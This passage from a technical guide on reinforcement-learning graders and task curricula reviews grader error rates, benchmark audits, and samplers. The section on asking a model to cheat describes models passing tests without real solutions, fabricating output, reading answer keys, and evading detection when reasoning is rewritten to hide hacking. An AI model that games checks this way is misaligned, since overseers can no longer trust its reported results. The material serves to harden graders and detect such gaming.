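$$p = s(1-n) + (1-s)f,$$

and the share of rewarded answers that are wrong is $(1-s)f/p$. With $f = 0.05$ and $n = 0$:

| True solve rate | Observed pass rate | Rewarded answers that are wrong |
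|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 24% | 17% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 0% | 5% | 100% |

The grader is the same in every row, but its passes become less reliable as tasks get harder because the policy produces more wrong answers for it to accept and fewer correct ones to outweigh them. At a solve rate of 2%, if errors are independent, 28% of sixteen-answer groups contain a correct answer, while 55% contain a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Under GRPO, these mistakes also produce some of the strongest updates. An impossible task still shows a pass rate of 5%, so samplers that favour hard but solvable problems tend to select it, as the next section explains.

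Rearranging the formula recovers the true solve rate from the observed one:

$$s = \frac{p - f}{1 - n - f}.$$

The denominator, usually written $J$, is the difference in expected reward between a correct and a wrong answer. A perfect grader has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero, wrong answers earn more reward on average than correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, where a rule-based checker had a false positive rate $f$ of 0 and a false negative rate $n$ of 0.104, so $J$ was 0.90. A language-model verifier had $f = 0.336$ and $n = 0.162$, so $J$ was 0.50. If that verifier had the same error rates on problems the policy solves 2% of the time, 95% of the answers it rewarded would be wrong.

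$J$ is a useful summary, but teams should still report both the false-positive and false-negative rates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems with a deliberately unreliable checker, varying the mix of errors while keeping $J$ the same. Gupta and Joshi report that, at $J = 0.3$, the trained model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with a clean checker.

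A small labelled set gives a poor estimate of the false positive rate $f$. Even if a grader rejects all 100 wrong answers in the set, $f$ could still be about 3%, and at a solve rate of 2% that would make about 60% of the rewarded answers wrong. For hard tasks, labelling a sample of the *accepted* answers is more efficient because it directly measures the share that are wrong.

Rejected answers are worth sampling too, but the result is easy to misread. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in one audit were correct. Converting this figure to $n$, the share of correct answers that are rejected, requires knowing how often the policy is right. If false positives are negligible, 38.5% implies $n = 63\%$ for a policy that solves half its problems and $n = 16\%$ for one that solves 80%. To save human labour, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under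 Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes estimating $n$ with a small rechecking model like the one described in the previous section, though the accuracy of the estimate depends on that model.

The rates can also vary with the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the model answering them. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers got stronger. A single average would have hidden both effects, so the team should measure each difficulty band separately and repeat the measurement as the policy improves. The labels need checking too. In another study, 16.4% of the answers that researchers had taken to be wrong were correct, because the reference answers were incomplete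 or the comparison with them had failed.

### What audits of test suites have found

OpenAI published two audits of test-based grading in 2026, both of benchmarks in the SWE-bench family. Each task is built from a reported problem in an open-source project and the code change that fixed it. A solution passes only if it makes certain failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that already passed. The original code must therefore fail and the original fix must pass. Checking this amounts to running two of the four scripts, doing nothing and doing the task well, and many faulty tasks pass the check.

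OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so most valid solutions crashed. In 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one task described only one of three bugs but tested for all three.

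OpenAI reviewed only the 138 difficult problems, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems it found are 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not review the rest. These flaws remained even though three experts had screened every problem when OpenAI assembled the set in 2024.

Some models passed the unreasonable tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for one of them, it recalled in its reasoning that the software's release notes named the required parameter. Using such a test as a training reward would favour remembering the original fix over repairing the code.

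OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Model-based investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 broken (27.4%), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Some tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, producing false positives. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the investigators for 4.1%.

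The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, through recall, luck or lenient tests. An independent audit of all 731 tasks, reported in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% are unsolvable. This category is narrower than OpenAI's category of broken tasks because it excludes tasks whose tests accept bad solutions.

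Both benchmarks are evaluation sets, and training environments have had much less scrutiny. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on R2E-Gym, a collection of environments for training coding agents, in which a known-incorrect solution passed in at least 25% of tasks. They also cite a study of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, whose tests accepted 15.3% of sampled programs that a larger test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong. Training on the lenient tests raised the recorded reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems nearly unchanged, so a lenient test suite makes the reward curve misleading but does not always damage the policy. Testing 16 sample programs per exercise before training was enough to predict where the tests would be too lenient.

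### Asking a model to cheat

A weakness in the reward that the policy can learn to trigger does far more harm than random errors, and a labelled set of ordinary answers may contain no examples of it. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy trained with this checker solved 0.6% of its arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

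To find such weaknesses before training, the team runs an adversarial check: it instructs a capable model to earn full reward without doing the task, then inspects every attempt that passes. One attempt per task is too few. On SWE-bench Verified, an attacker that could learn from its failures found a passing but incorrect solution for 28.5% of sampled tasks, compared with 18.4% on a single attempt.

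Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, applied this check to 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. In these tasks a model works at a computer's command line, for example to configure a server, and a script tests the result. The researchers told the model to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended, and ran more than 40,000 attempts. A language-model judge separated exploits from legitimate solutions and failures, which left 395 candidate tasks. The researchers then attacked these more thoroughly with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. After automated classification and manual spot checks, they confirmed 331 tasks as exploitable.

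The dataset holds 3,632 exploit trajectories, or full records of successful cheating. About 62% contain a solution that passes the tests but implements no real logic, 29% contain fabricated output, and in 15% the model read the test script or an answer key. These categories overlap. Between 13% and 24% of the tasks in each benchmark were exploitable. A later paper, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), reports 323 exploitable tasks after removing duplicates and gives the share as 16% of 1,968. That total counts 108 shared tasks twice, and the share is 17% of the 1,860 distinct tasks.

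The choice of attacker affects the result. Even when told to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 48% of its rewarded attempts, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A team that tested only with an attacker that often solves tasks legitimately could wrongly conclude that its grader was sound. Because the attackers were told to cheat, the dataset shows that these tasks contain exploits but doesn't show how often ordinary training would find them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) approaches the question of frequency by planting known loopholes in 89 tasks and counting how often a model uses them, though it can't detect other loopholes.

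Reviewers also need to keep the attacker's written reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to identify exploits, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate solutions. It caught 82% from full records, 62% after a model had rewritten the records to remove open mentions of hacking, and 44% from actions and results alone. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) found that 34% of the rewritten records still referred to the instruction to cheat. The judge caught 71% of the exploits in a test sample without such records, so the leftover references do not seem to have inflated the 62% figure.

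Zhong and colleagues turned the check into a loop with three models. One attacks the grader, another patches it, and a third attempts the task without cheating to confirm that the patched grader still accepts valid work. Letting the attacker read the grader's code helped it find exploits. On one task, it found a type that 49 attempts without the code had missed. On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, the loop cut the success rate of publicly known attacks from 62% to zero. On 77 command-line tasks, it cut the success rate of known attacks only from 50% to 39%, and cut that of unaided attacks from 39% to 17%.

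The patches also made the graders reject more honest attempts. On the command-line tasks, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, where the researchers used a fixed reference solution in place of the honest model, the final patched grader rejected every honest attempt until they had the patching model relax two of the defences. A team that hardens a grader should therefore remeasure both $n$ and $f$.

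### Comparing two rewards without training

Any such patch creates a new reward function, and the team may want to measure how much it differs from the old one before training. Comparing raw reward values can mislead, because doubling a reward or adding a potential-based shaping term changes nearly every value without changing which policy is best. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that neither change affects.

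EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for a step out of state $x$ when the action and the next state are drawn at random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. The standardised reward is

$$R_{\text{std}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m.$$

The terms $m(s)$ and $m(s')$ cancel the part of the reward that comes from being in $s$ or arriving in $s'$, and the last term removes any constant shift. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

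In the two-state example from the previous section, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and uniform random draws, the standard form of the potential-based term for moving between A and B is exactly zero. The careless version, which gives +1 for going from A to B and nothing for returning, becomes about +0.25 for a move in either direction and −0.25 for staying put. The standard form makes explicit the reward for moving back and forth, which was hidden in the original rule.

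Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much true return a policy can lose by optimising the other reward. The limit is

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward and $K$ grows when the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the optimal policies make. The guarantee is loose. For a reward of size 1 everywhere, it improves on the obvious limit only if the distance is below $1/(8K)$.

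The main weakness in practice is coverage, because the measured distance can miss differences between rewards in places the sampled transitions rarely reach. In a maze task, the researchers built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except that it gave an even larger reward near a spot far from the goal. Measured on transitions from a random policy, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 of a learned reward that trained a near-expert policy. On an expert's transitions, it was below 0.0001. The random policy rarely reached the spot, and the expert was even less likely to. A mixture of the two reached it often enough to raise the distance to 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage failed, with an average return of about −30, compared with −5 for those trained on the true reward.

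Later work found other gaps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the standard form needs reward values for random pairs of states, including pairs absent from a learned reward model's training data, where its output is unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related case where the team can sample only a few transitions. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound", so a small distance can still allow a loss that is large relative to the environment's range of possible returns.

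EPIC also needs a second reward to compare with, and a team rarely has the true reward as a formula, so it is most useful for comparing versions of a reward, for instance to confirm that rewritten code still computes the same thing. Two graders that score only finished answers can be compared more simply, by scoring the same answers with both and correlating the scores. Gleave and colleagues tested this kind of correlation on whole episodes and found that varied starting states could distort the result, giving a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. Correlating the scores separately for each prompt avoids that problem, because every answer then has the same starting point. The sample should include the exploits from the adversarial check, since two graders can agree on every ordinary answer and differ only on those.

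## Choosing tasks by difficulty as the policy improves

Once the reward has passed its tests, the team has to choose which tasks to train the policy on. Difficulty matters under GRPO because a group whose answers all get the same score gives no update, yet takes as much compute to generate and grade as any other. As the policy improves, different tasks produce these groups, so a selection that works well early in a run may be mostly useless later.

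### How often a group gives no update

Suppose the grader returns 0 or 1 and accepts each answer to a task with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ answers pass with probability $p^G$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that a group gives no update is therefore

$$P_{\text{no update}} = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate $p$ | No update, $G = 8$ | No update, $G = 16$ | Answers per useful group, $G = 8$ | Reward variance $p(1-p)$ |
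|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 8 | 0.25 |
| 30% or 70% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 8.5 | 0.21 |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 2.8% | 9.6 | 0.16 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 14 | 0.09 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 24 | 0.048 |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 104 | 0.0099 |

Larger groups help less than they appear to in the third column. At a pass rate of 1%, it takes about 108 answers to get a useful group of sixteen, slightly more than for a useful group of eight.

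The variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$, also peaks at a 50% pass rate. With two answers per group, the chance that a group is mixed is $2p(1-p)$, exactly twice the variance. In larger groups, the two are no longer proportional. With eight answers, lowering the pass rate from 50% to 20% cuts the variance by more than a third but still leaves 83% of groups mixed.

Variance also determines how large the update is. *ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) derives the average size of a GRPO advantage. An accepted answer occurs with probability $p$ and has an advantage of $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A rejected answer occurs with probability $1-p$ and has an advantage of size $p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average size is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, twice the multiplier $\sigma$ in Bay and Yearick's formula. It is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.6 at 10% and 0.2 at 1%. Many samplers therefore aim for pass rates near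 50%, where updates are largest, although large updates are not necessarily useful.

A group whose advantages are all zero produces no update only if there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaCuRL*, the KL term remains and pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If a run has many such groups, the policy can lose some of what it has learned, so they switch the KL term off for those groups.

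### Fixed orders and pass-rate filters

The simplest sampler sorts the tasks from easy to hard before training and works through them in that order. The difficulty scores may come from human labels or another model, so scoring requires no rollouts by the policy. But Li and colleagues object that such labels don't capture which tasks are difficult for the policy, and a fixed timetable doesn't adjust to its progress. If the timetable allows 1,000 steps for the first stage and the policy reaches 99% success after 200, then 92% of groups of eight rollouts in the remaining 800 steps give no update.

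AdaCuRL measures difficulty with the policy and lets its progress set the pace:

1. The policy writes five answers to every problem, and the sampler sorts the problems into three bins, for 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5 correct answers.
2. The team draws a chosen number of problems from each bin, and the policy writes 100 answers to each. The difficulty of a problem is 1 minus the share of correct answers.
3. The sampler drops problems with an estimated difficulty above 0.95 or below 0.05, sorts the rest from easy to hard and cuts the list into $K$ equal buckets.
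4. Training begins on the easiest bucket. A competence score $c$ starts at 0 and changes after every $M$ training samples from the newest bucket, according to their average reward $\bar r$:

$$c \leftarrow c + (\bar r - 0.5)\,\max(1-c,\ \gamma).$$

5. When $c$ reaches $(k-1)/K$, bucket $k$ joins the training set and the earlier buckets stay in it.

Here $\gamma$ is a floor on the step size, set to 0.5, not a discount factor. With five buckets, an average reward of 0.7 on the first raises $c$ from 0 to 0.2, just enough to add the second. An average below 0.5 lowers $c$, so if the policy stays below 50% on a bucket, no harder buckets are added.

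For a pool of about 100,000 problems from which the team keeps 10,000, the first pass takes 500,000 answers and the second takes a million, compared with 10 million for sampling 100 answers to every problem. But the first pass is crude. A problem the policy solves half the time lands in the middle bin only 62.5% of the time. The filter can also discard useful problems. At a pass rate of 4%, which is below AdaCuRL's threshold, 48% of groups of sixteen answers still contain at least one correct answer.

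These estimates describe the policy before training, so they become outdated as it learns. After the first round, Li and colleagues repeat the measurement, drop problems with a difficulty below 0.2, and readmit problems that were previously too hard.

### Resampling until every group is mixed

A sampler can avoid estimating difficulty by checking the scores of the policy's answers and discarding groups in which every answer scored the same. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system for language models, calls this *dynamic sampling*. The sampler draws a batch of prompts, the policy writes 16 answers to each, and the grader scores them. The sampler adds the groups with mixed scores to a buffer and repeats the process until the buffer holds 512 groups. Then the policy updates.

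Without the filter, the share of prompts whose answers were all correct kept rising during training, so each batch contained fewer and fewer useful groups. The filter was the last of several changes to the recipe, and adding it raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

This score is always up to date because it comes from the current policy's answers, but every discarded group wastes rollouts. If 60% of groups are uniform, filling a batch of 512 takes about 1,280 prompts and 20,480 answers, instead of 8,192 answers. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training, because when all machines wait for the longest answers, those answers determine how long generation takes anyway. But McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, found that dynamic sampling took substantially longer than uniform sampling. The slowdown probably depends on how much spare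 generating capacity a system has.

The filter also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and half have 1%. The filter keeps nearly every group of sixteen answers from the easier half but only 15% from the harder half, so hard prompts make up only 13% of the final batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for concentrating training on a narrow band of medium difficulty. It proposes adapting the number of answers to the prompt, so that even hard prompts can yield a group with both correct and incorrect answers. At a pass rate of 1%, the first correct answer takes 100 attempts on average, so the number of attempts needs a limit.

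*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but enlarges the advantage of correct answers on hard prompts, which takes fewer than 30 lines of extra code. If the grader accepts a wrong answer to one of these prompts, the method amplifies the mistake, and false positives make up a larger share of rewarded answers on hard tasks than on easier ones.

### Learning progress and bandits

A cheaper approach is to predict which tasks will be useful and generate answers only for those. One possible score is *learning progress*, the change in performance on a task over a period of training. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, define it for task $m$ as

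$$LP(m) = P(m;\pi_{i+n}) - P(m;\pi_i),$$

where $P(m;\pi_i)$ is the policy's performance on the task after $i$ curriculum decisions. A typical sampler keeps a moving average of each task's pass rate, estimates its recent slope, and gives more practice to tasks with steeper slopes. It also draws some tasks at random, so that it can notice changes elsewhere.

Training rollouts can supply the pass rates without extra sampling, but the estimates are noisy. For a task with a pass rate of 50%, the difference between the pass rates measured in two periods, with eight answers in each, has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Reducing this to 2.5 points takes 800 answers in each period. Samplers can pool related tasks or run separate evaluations, but pooling hides differences within a category and separate evaluations require more rollouts.

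Pappalardo and colleagues also show that choosing the task with the most expected progress is optimal only under strong assumptions. It is optimal if all tasks matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practising it doesn't change how much the policy can learn later. A curriculum is useful largely because the last two assumptions are false. Before training, the researchers therefore asked a language model which of 256 goals in the game Craftax would help with others, and combined its answers with measured progress. The gains were largest when they wanted the policy to learn one particular goal.

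Other samplers treat choosing tasks as a *bandit* problem. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and observes only the rewards of the options it picks, so it has to balance good options against untested ones. Gu and colleagues describe two earlier examples. Self-Evolving Curriculum groups problems into categories and favours those with a large average absolute advantage. Prompt Curriculum Learning trains a network to predict each prompt's pass rate and picks the prompts with predictions closest to a target, usually 50%.

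Their own method, Actor-Curator, scores a problem by how much the last update seems to have improved the policy on it:

1. The sampler draws a set of candidate problems from the full collection.
2. A second network, the *curator*, assigns each candidate a weight, and the sampler draws the training batch according to those weights.
3. The policy answers the problems and updates as usual.
4. The updated policy processes the same $n$ answers to each problem once more, to show how their probabilities have changed. The estimated improvement on problem $x$ is

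$$\hat A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid x)}\,A(y_j \mid x),$$

where $A(y_j \mid x)$ is the reward of answer $y_j$ minus the average reward for the problem.

5. The curator changes its weights in favour of problems with high estimates, after a correction for how likely each problem was to be selected.

Suppose one of four answers is correct, so its advantage is +0.75 and each wrong answer's is −0.25. If the update makes the correct answer 20% more likely and each wrong one 5% less likely, the estimated improvement in the pass rate is $(1.2 \times 0.75 - 3 \times 0.95 \times 0.25)/4 = 0.047$, or nearly five percentage points. If the probabilities don't change, the estimate is zero.

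The method needs no extra rollouts, and it added about 9% to training time with a 0.6-billion-parameter curator and a 3-billion-parameter policy. Because the curator reads the text of each problem, it can also score problems the policy has never attempted. Its scores can still become outdated as the policy changes, since each step gives feedback only on the selected problems.

McKenzie and colleagues' sampler, Bayesian Manifold Curriculum, scores problems by the variance of the rewards in a group, but it shares information between similar problems. Before training, it arranges problems in a tree according to the policy's internal representations of them, with broad types near the root and single problems at the leaves. It stores an expected score and an uncertainty for every problem and combines these into estimates for each branch.

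To pick each problem for the batch, the sampler starts at the root. At each step, it draws a random value for each branch from the range of plausible values for that branch and follows the branch with the highest draw, until it reaches a problem. This procedure, called *Thompson sampling*, usually picks branches with high estimates but sometimes tries uncertain ones.

The update rule gives earlier evidence less weight when a new result is surprising. In a simplified version of the rule, suppose a problem has an expected score of 0.8, an uncertainty of 0.2 and earlier evidence worth four observations. A new score of 0.7 lowers the expected score only to 0.78. A new score of 0.4 lowers it to 0.43, because a result two standard deviations away removes nearly all the weight of the earlier evidence. The uncertainty also grows while a problem goes unsampled. After an initial pass over all the problems,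 which the experiments used but the method doesn't require, the scores come from ordinary training rollouts.

### Regret in generated environments

In games and robotics, a program can often generate unlimited mazes, tracks or terrains, but many of them are impossible to complete. Selecting environments with high *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's return, avoids the impossible ones because regret is zero when no policy can succeed. Selecting environments only because the policy fails in them would favor impossible ones.

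The best achievable return is usually unknown, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) estimates it with a second policy. Its method, PAIRED, trains three networks: a generator that builds environments, a *protagonist*, which is the policy the designers want, and an *antagonist*. Both policies play each new environment, and the regret estimate is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The protagonist learns to reduce this difference, while the generator and antagonist learn to increase it. If the antagonist reaches a maze's exit for a reward of 0.9 and the protagonist fails, the regret is 0.9. If both fail, the regret is zero, so the generator gets no reward for that maze.

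The second policy roughly doubles the number of rollouts. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the antagonist's skill, since a solvable environment that neither policy can solve scores the same as an impossible one. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes how the generator can also over-exploit differences between the two policies and then produce simple racing tracks instead of increasingly difficult ones.

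*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) takes levels from an existing generator and chooses which ones to replay. Scoring the levels requires a value network, as in PPO, which predicts the return from each state. After each episode, the sampler sets the level's score to the average absolute value of the advantage estimates over all steps. A high score means that the value network's predictions were poor. Jiang et al. argue that levels at the limit of the policy's ability score high because the policy succeeds only intermittently, while levels far beyond its ability score low because the value network correctly predicts failure.

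The sampler either draws an unseen level or replays an old one. In the standard version, the chance of replaying a level depends on the rank of its score, with weights of $1$, $1/2$, $1/3$ and so on when the temperature is 1. A second rule favours levels the policy has not played recently. Suppose the levels ranked first, second and third were last played 10, 100 and 1,000 episodes ago. Ranks alone give them 55%, 27% and 18% of replays. If the second rule has a weight of 10%, the shares become 49%, 25% and 25%.

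| Sampler | Score | Extra rollouts | When the score goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | difficulty label | none | as the policy improves |
| AdaCuRL | pass rate before the round; average reward on the newest bucket | 5 per problem, then 100 per selected problem | pass rates age during a round; the average reward stays current |
| Dynamic sampling | whether the group is mixed | every discarded group | never |
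| Learning progress | recent change in pass rate | none, or regular evaluations | between visits to a task |
| Actor-Curator | estimated improvement from the last update | none | when the policy changes faster than the curator learns |
| Bayesian Manifold Curriculum | reward variance | none | between visits; uncertainty grows meanwhile |
| PAIRED | antagonist's return minus protagonist's | the antagonist's episodes | when the antagonist falls behind the best achievable play |
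| Prioritized Level Replay | average size of the advantage estimates | none | between visits; old levels get extra replays |

### When the policy solves nothing

All these samplers work poorly on a task the policy never solves. AdaCuRL drops the task, dynamic sampling discards every group, and the measured learning progress is zero. If the grader accepts the reference solution, a team can start by sampling more answers. A task with no success in 100 attempts could still have a pass rate of 3%, and at that rate 39% of groups of sixteen contain at least one correct answer.

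Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the case where more sampling doesn't help. Their prompt lists the connections between numbered nodes in a star-shaped graph and names the centre and the end of one branch. The model must output the nodes on the path between them. In the hard version, the centre has ten branches of length ten. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, got five attempts at each graph and never solved one. The researchers ruled out training on worked solutions first, to isolate what reinforcement learning could do.

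They tried four algorithms, and all four ended with a success rate of zero:

- *Dr. GRPO*, a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, had no differences in reward to learn from.
- *VinePPO* credits each reasoning step with the change in success rate that it causes, estimated from three continuations before and after the step. Since every continuation failed, every change was zero.
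- *Rewarding Progress* also scores steps, but uses a different policy, the prover, to write the continuations. The default prover never succeeded either. Two stronger provers, trained on easier graphs or a mixture, could solve 65% and 85% of the hard ones and gave non-zero step scores about 50% and 60% of the time. The policy still failed, and often filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the policy.
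- *Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning* rewards getting at least one correct answer among several attempts, to encourage variety. When failure is almost certain, its formula gives wrong answers very large negative weights, and the policy again collapsed into repetition. A stronger KL penalty prevented the collapse but produced no learning.

Poor implementations are an unlikely explanation, because all four algorithms learned a version with three branches of length three, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time. The experiment also shows that a dense shaping reward estimated from final outcomes provides little signal when successes are rare.

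When Prakash and Buvanesh added an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of length five, to the training set, plain Dr. GRPO learned the hard task as well. The easier graphs seem to have taught a method that also works on larger ones, such as following a branch to its end, backtracking and trying the next. The prover trained only on these easier graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. At that pass rate, 88% of groups of five give an update.

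Mixing easier graphs into the training data didn't help the policy solve the hard ones. When the easy graphs had two branches of length five, the policy learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. When they had five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. In both runs the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the policy solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. An easy task is useful here only if solving it requires something the hard task also requires.

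That is difficult to judge in advance for most subjects, but in the study, training on an equal mixture of all four kinds of graph also raised the reward to 1.0, so the two unhelpful kinds did no lasting harm. A team facing zero rewards can therefore start with every level of difficulty it has, including the hard tasks. The evidence comes from one artificial puzzle and one small model, and the method still needs some tasks that the policy can already solve.

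### A coin-flip grader

Suppose a task is impossible but its grader accepts half of all answers at random, perhaps because a unit test depends on timing. The 50% pass rate gives the task the highest possible variance and the largest average advantage magnitude, so a variance-based sampler ranks it first. Because acceptance doesn't depend on the answer's content, the updates cancel out on average, but they still add noise and take the place of updates from real tasks.

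The table compares this task with three others. It gives each task's true pass rate before and after a period of training, and the scores are calculated from the later rate.

| Task | Pass rate | Variance | Average absolute advantage | Absolute learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, coin-flip grader | 50% → 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Being learned | 20% → 30% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
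| Being forgotten | 95% → 85% | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Never solved | 0% → 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learning-progress sampler demotes the coin-flip task because its pass rate never changes, but this requires precise measurements. With eight answers in each of two periods, chance alone produces an average absolute difference of 0.20, twice the real progress in the second row, so the sampler would also favour the coin-flip task. With 800 answers in each period, the average difference falls to 0.02.

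More elaborate scores don't necessarily solve the problem. Bayesian Manifold Curriculum uses reward variance, so repeated visits to such a task would make its high value estimate more certain. Its tree could also spread the error, because a cluster of such tasks would raise the estimate for the whole branch.

Prioritized Level Replay has a similar weakness. When a level's outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the value network's best prediction is 0.5, and every outcome differs from it by 0.5, however long training lasts. Jiang and colleagues assume that large errors mark levels at the edge of the policy's ability, which isn't true when the errors come from chance.

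Actor-Curator measures improvement using the same answers and rewards that produced the update. Suppose a grader that randomly accepts half of all answers accepts two of four, and the update makes those two 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The estimated improvement is $(2 \times 1.1 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.5)/4 = 0.05$, although new answers would still pass half the time. Gu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but the proof assumes the updated policy is independent of the sampled answers. They also state that the method needs a reliable reward signal. Measuring improvement on fresh answers would remove this error but require more rollouts.

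PAIRED would do better in principle. Both of its policies would pass half the time, so the difference between their results would average zero, though a comparison over only a few episodes would again be noisy.

When a task stays near a 50% success rate without improving, the team can check the grader by grading the same answers twice. If the verdicts change, the grader is random, and the team can remove the task without generating new answers. Consistent graders can cause a milder form of the problem. An impossible task with a false positive rate of 5% has a reward variance of 0.048, almost five times that of a real task that the policy solves 1% of the time.

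### Forgetting and loss of variety

A sampler that moves on to harder tasks may let the policy lose skills it has learned. AdaCuRL reduces this risk by keeping earlier buckets in the training set. Absolute learning progress also helps, because a drop in a task's pass rate raises its score as much as an equal gain would. The third row of the table above shows such a task, which a sampler that counted only improvement would ignore.

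Both remedies depend on continuing to sample old tasks. Dynamic sampling does this automatically if it draws from the full set, since an old task's groups become mixed again once the policy starts to fail it. A filter that has deleted the task gets no new results, so it can't detect the decline in performance. Reserving part of each batch for dropped tasks solves this, but detection is slow. In a batch of 512 prompts, a 5% reserve is about 26 prompts, and one pass through 17,000 problems would take more than 650 steps. Testing a few problems from each category would reveal a widespread decline sooner.

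Selecting tasks by difficulty can also narrow the range of subjects. McKenzie and colleagues trained models on 17,000 mathematics problems and found that dynamic sampling did poorly on Chinese mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Every group it used contained both correct and incorrect answers, so a lack of updates can't explain the result. They suggest that the original code is responsible, because it fills the batch in order of arrival and skips surplus prompts. In an unbalanced dataset, this can remove a disproportionate share of the rarer types of prompt. The explanation fits the results, but they did not isolate its effect on the benchmarks.

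Selecting individual problems by variance avoided the skipped prompts but still favoured common types. The tree in Bayesian Manifold Curriculum gave rarer types more practice. The resulting policy did well on GPQA-Diamond but worse on several standard mathematics tests, and no sampler was best on every benchmark. Two samplers can therefore produce equally strong updates but train different skills, so a team needs to track which types of problem fill its batches as well as how many groups are mixed.

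McKenzie and colleagues also built a version that favours training problems similar to a chosen set of target problems. This changed what the policy became good at while keeping the updates about as strong. The targets never enter training, but they influence what the policy practises, so a benchmark used as the target set is no longer an independent test, and the team needs a separate set of problems for the final evaluation.

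## Staging start states, environments, horizons and reward terms

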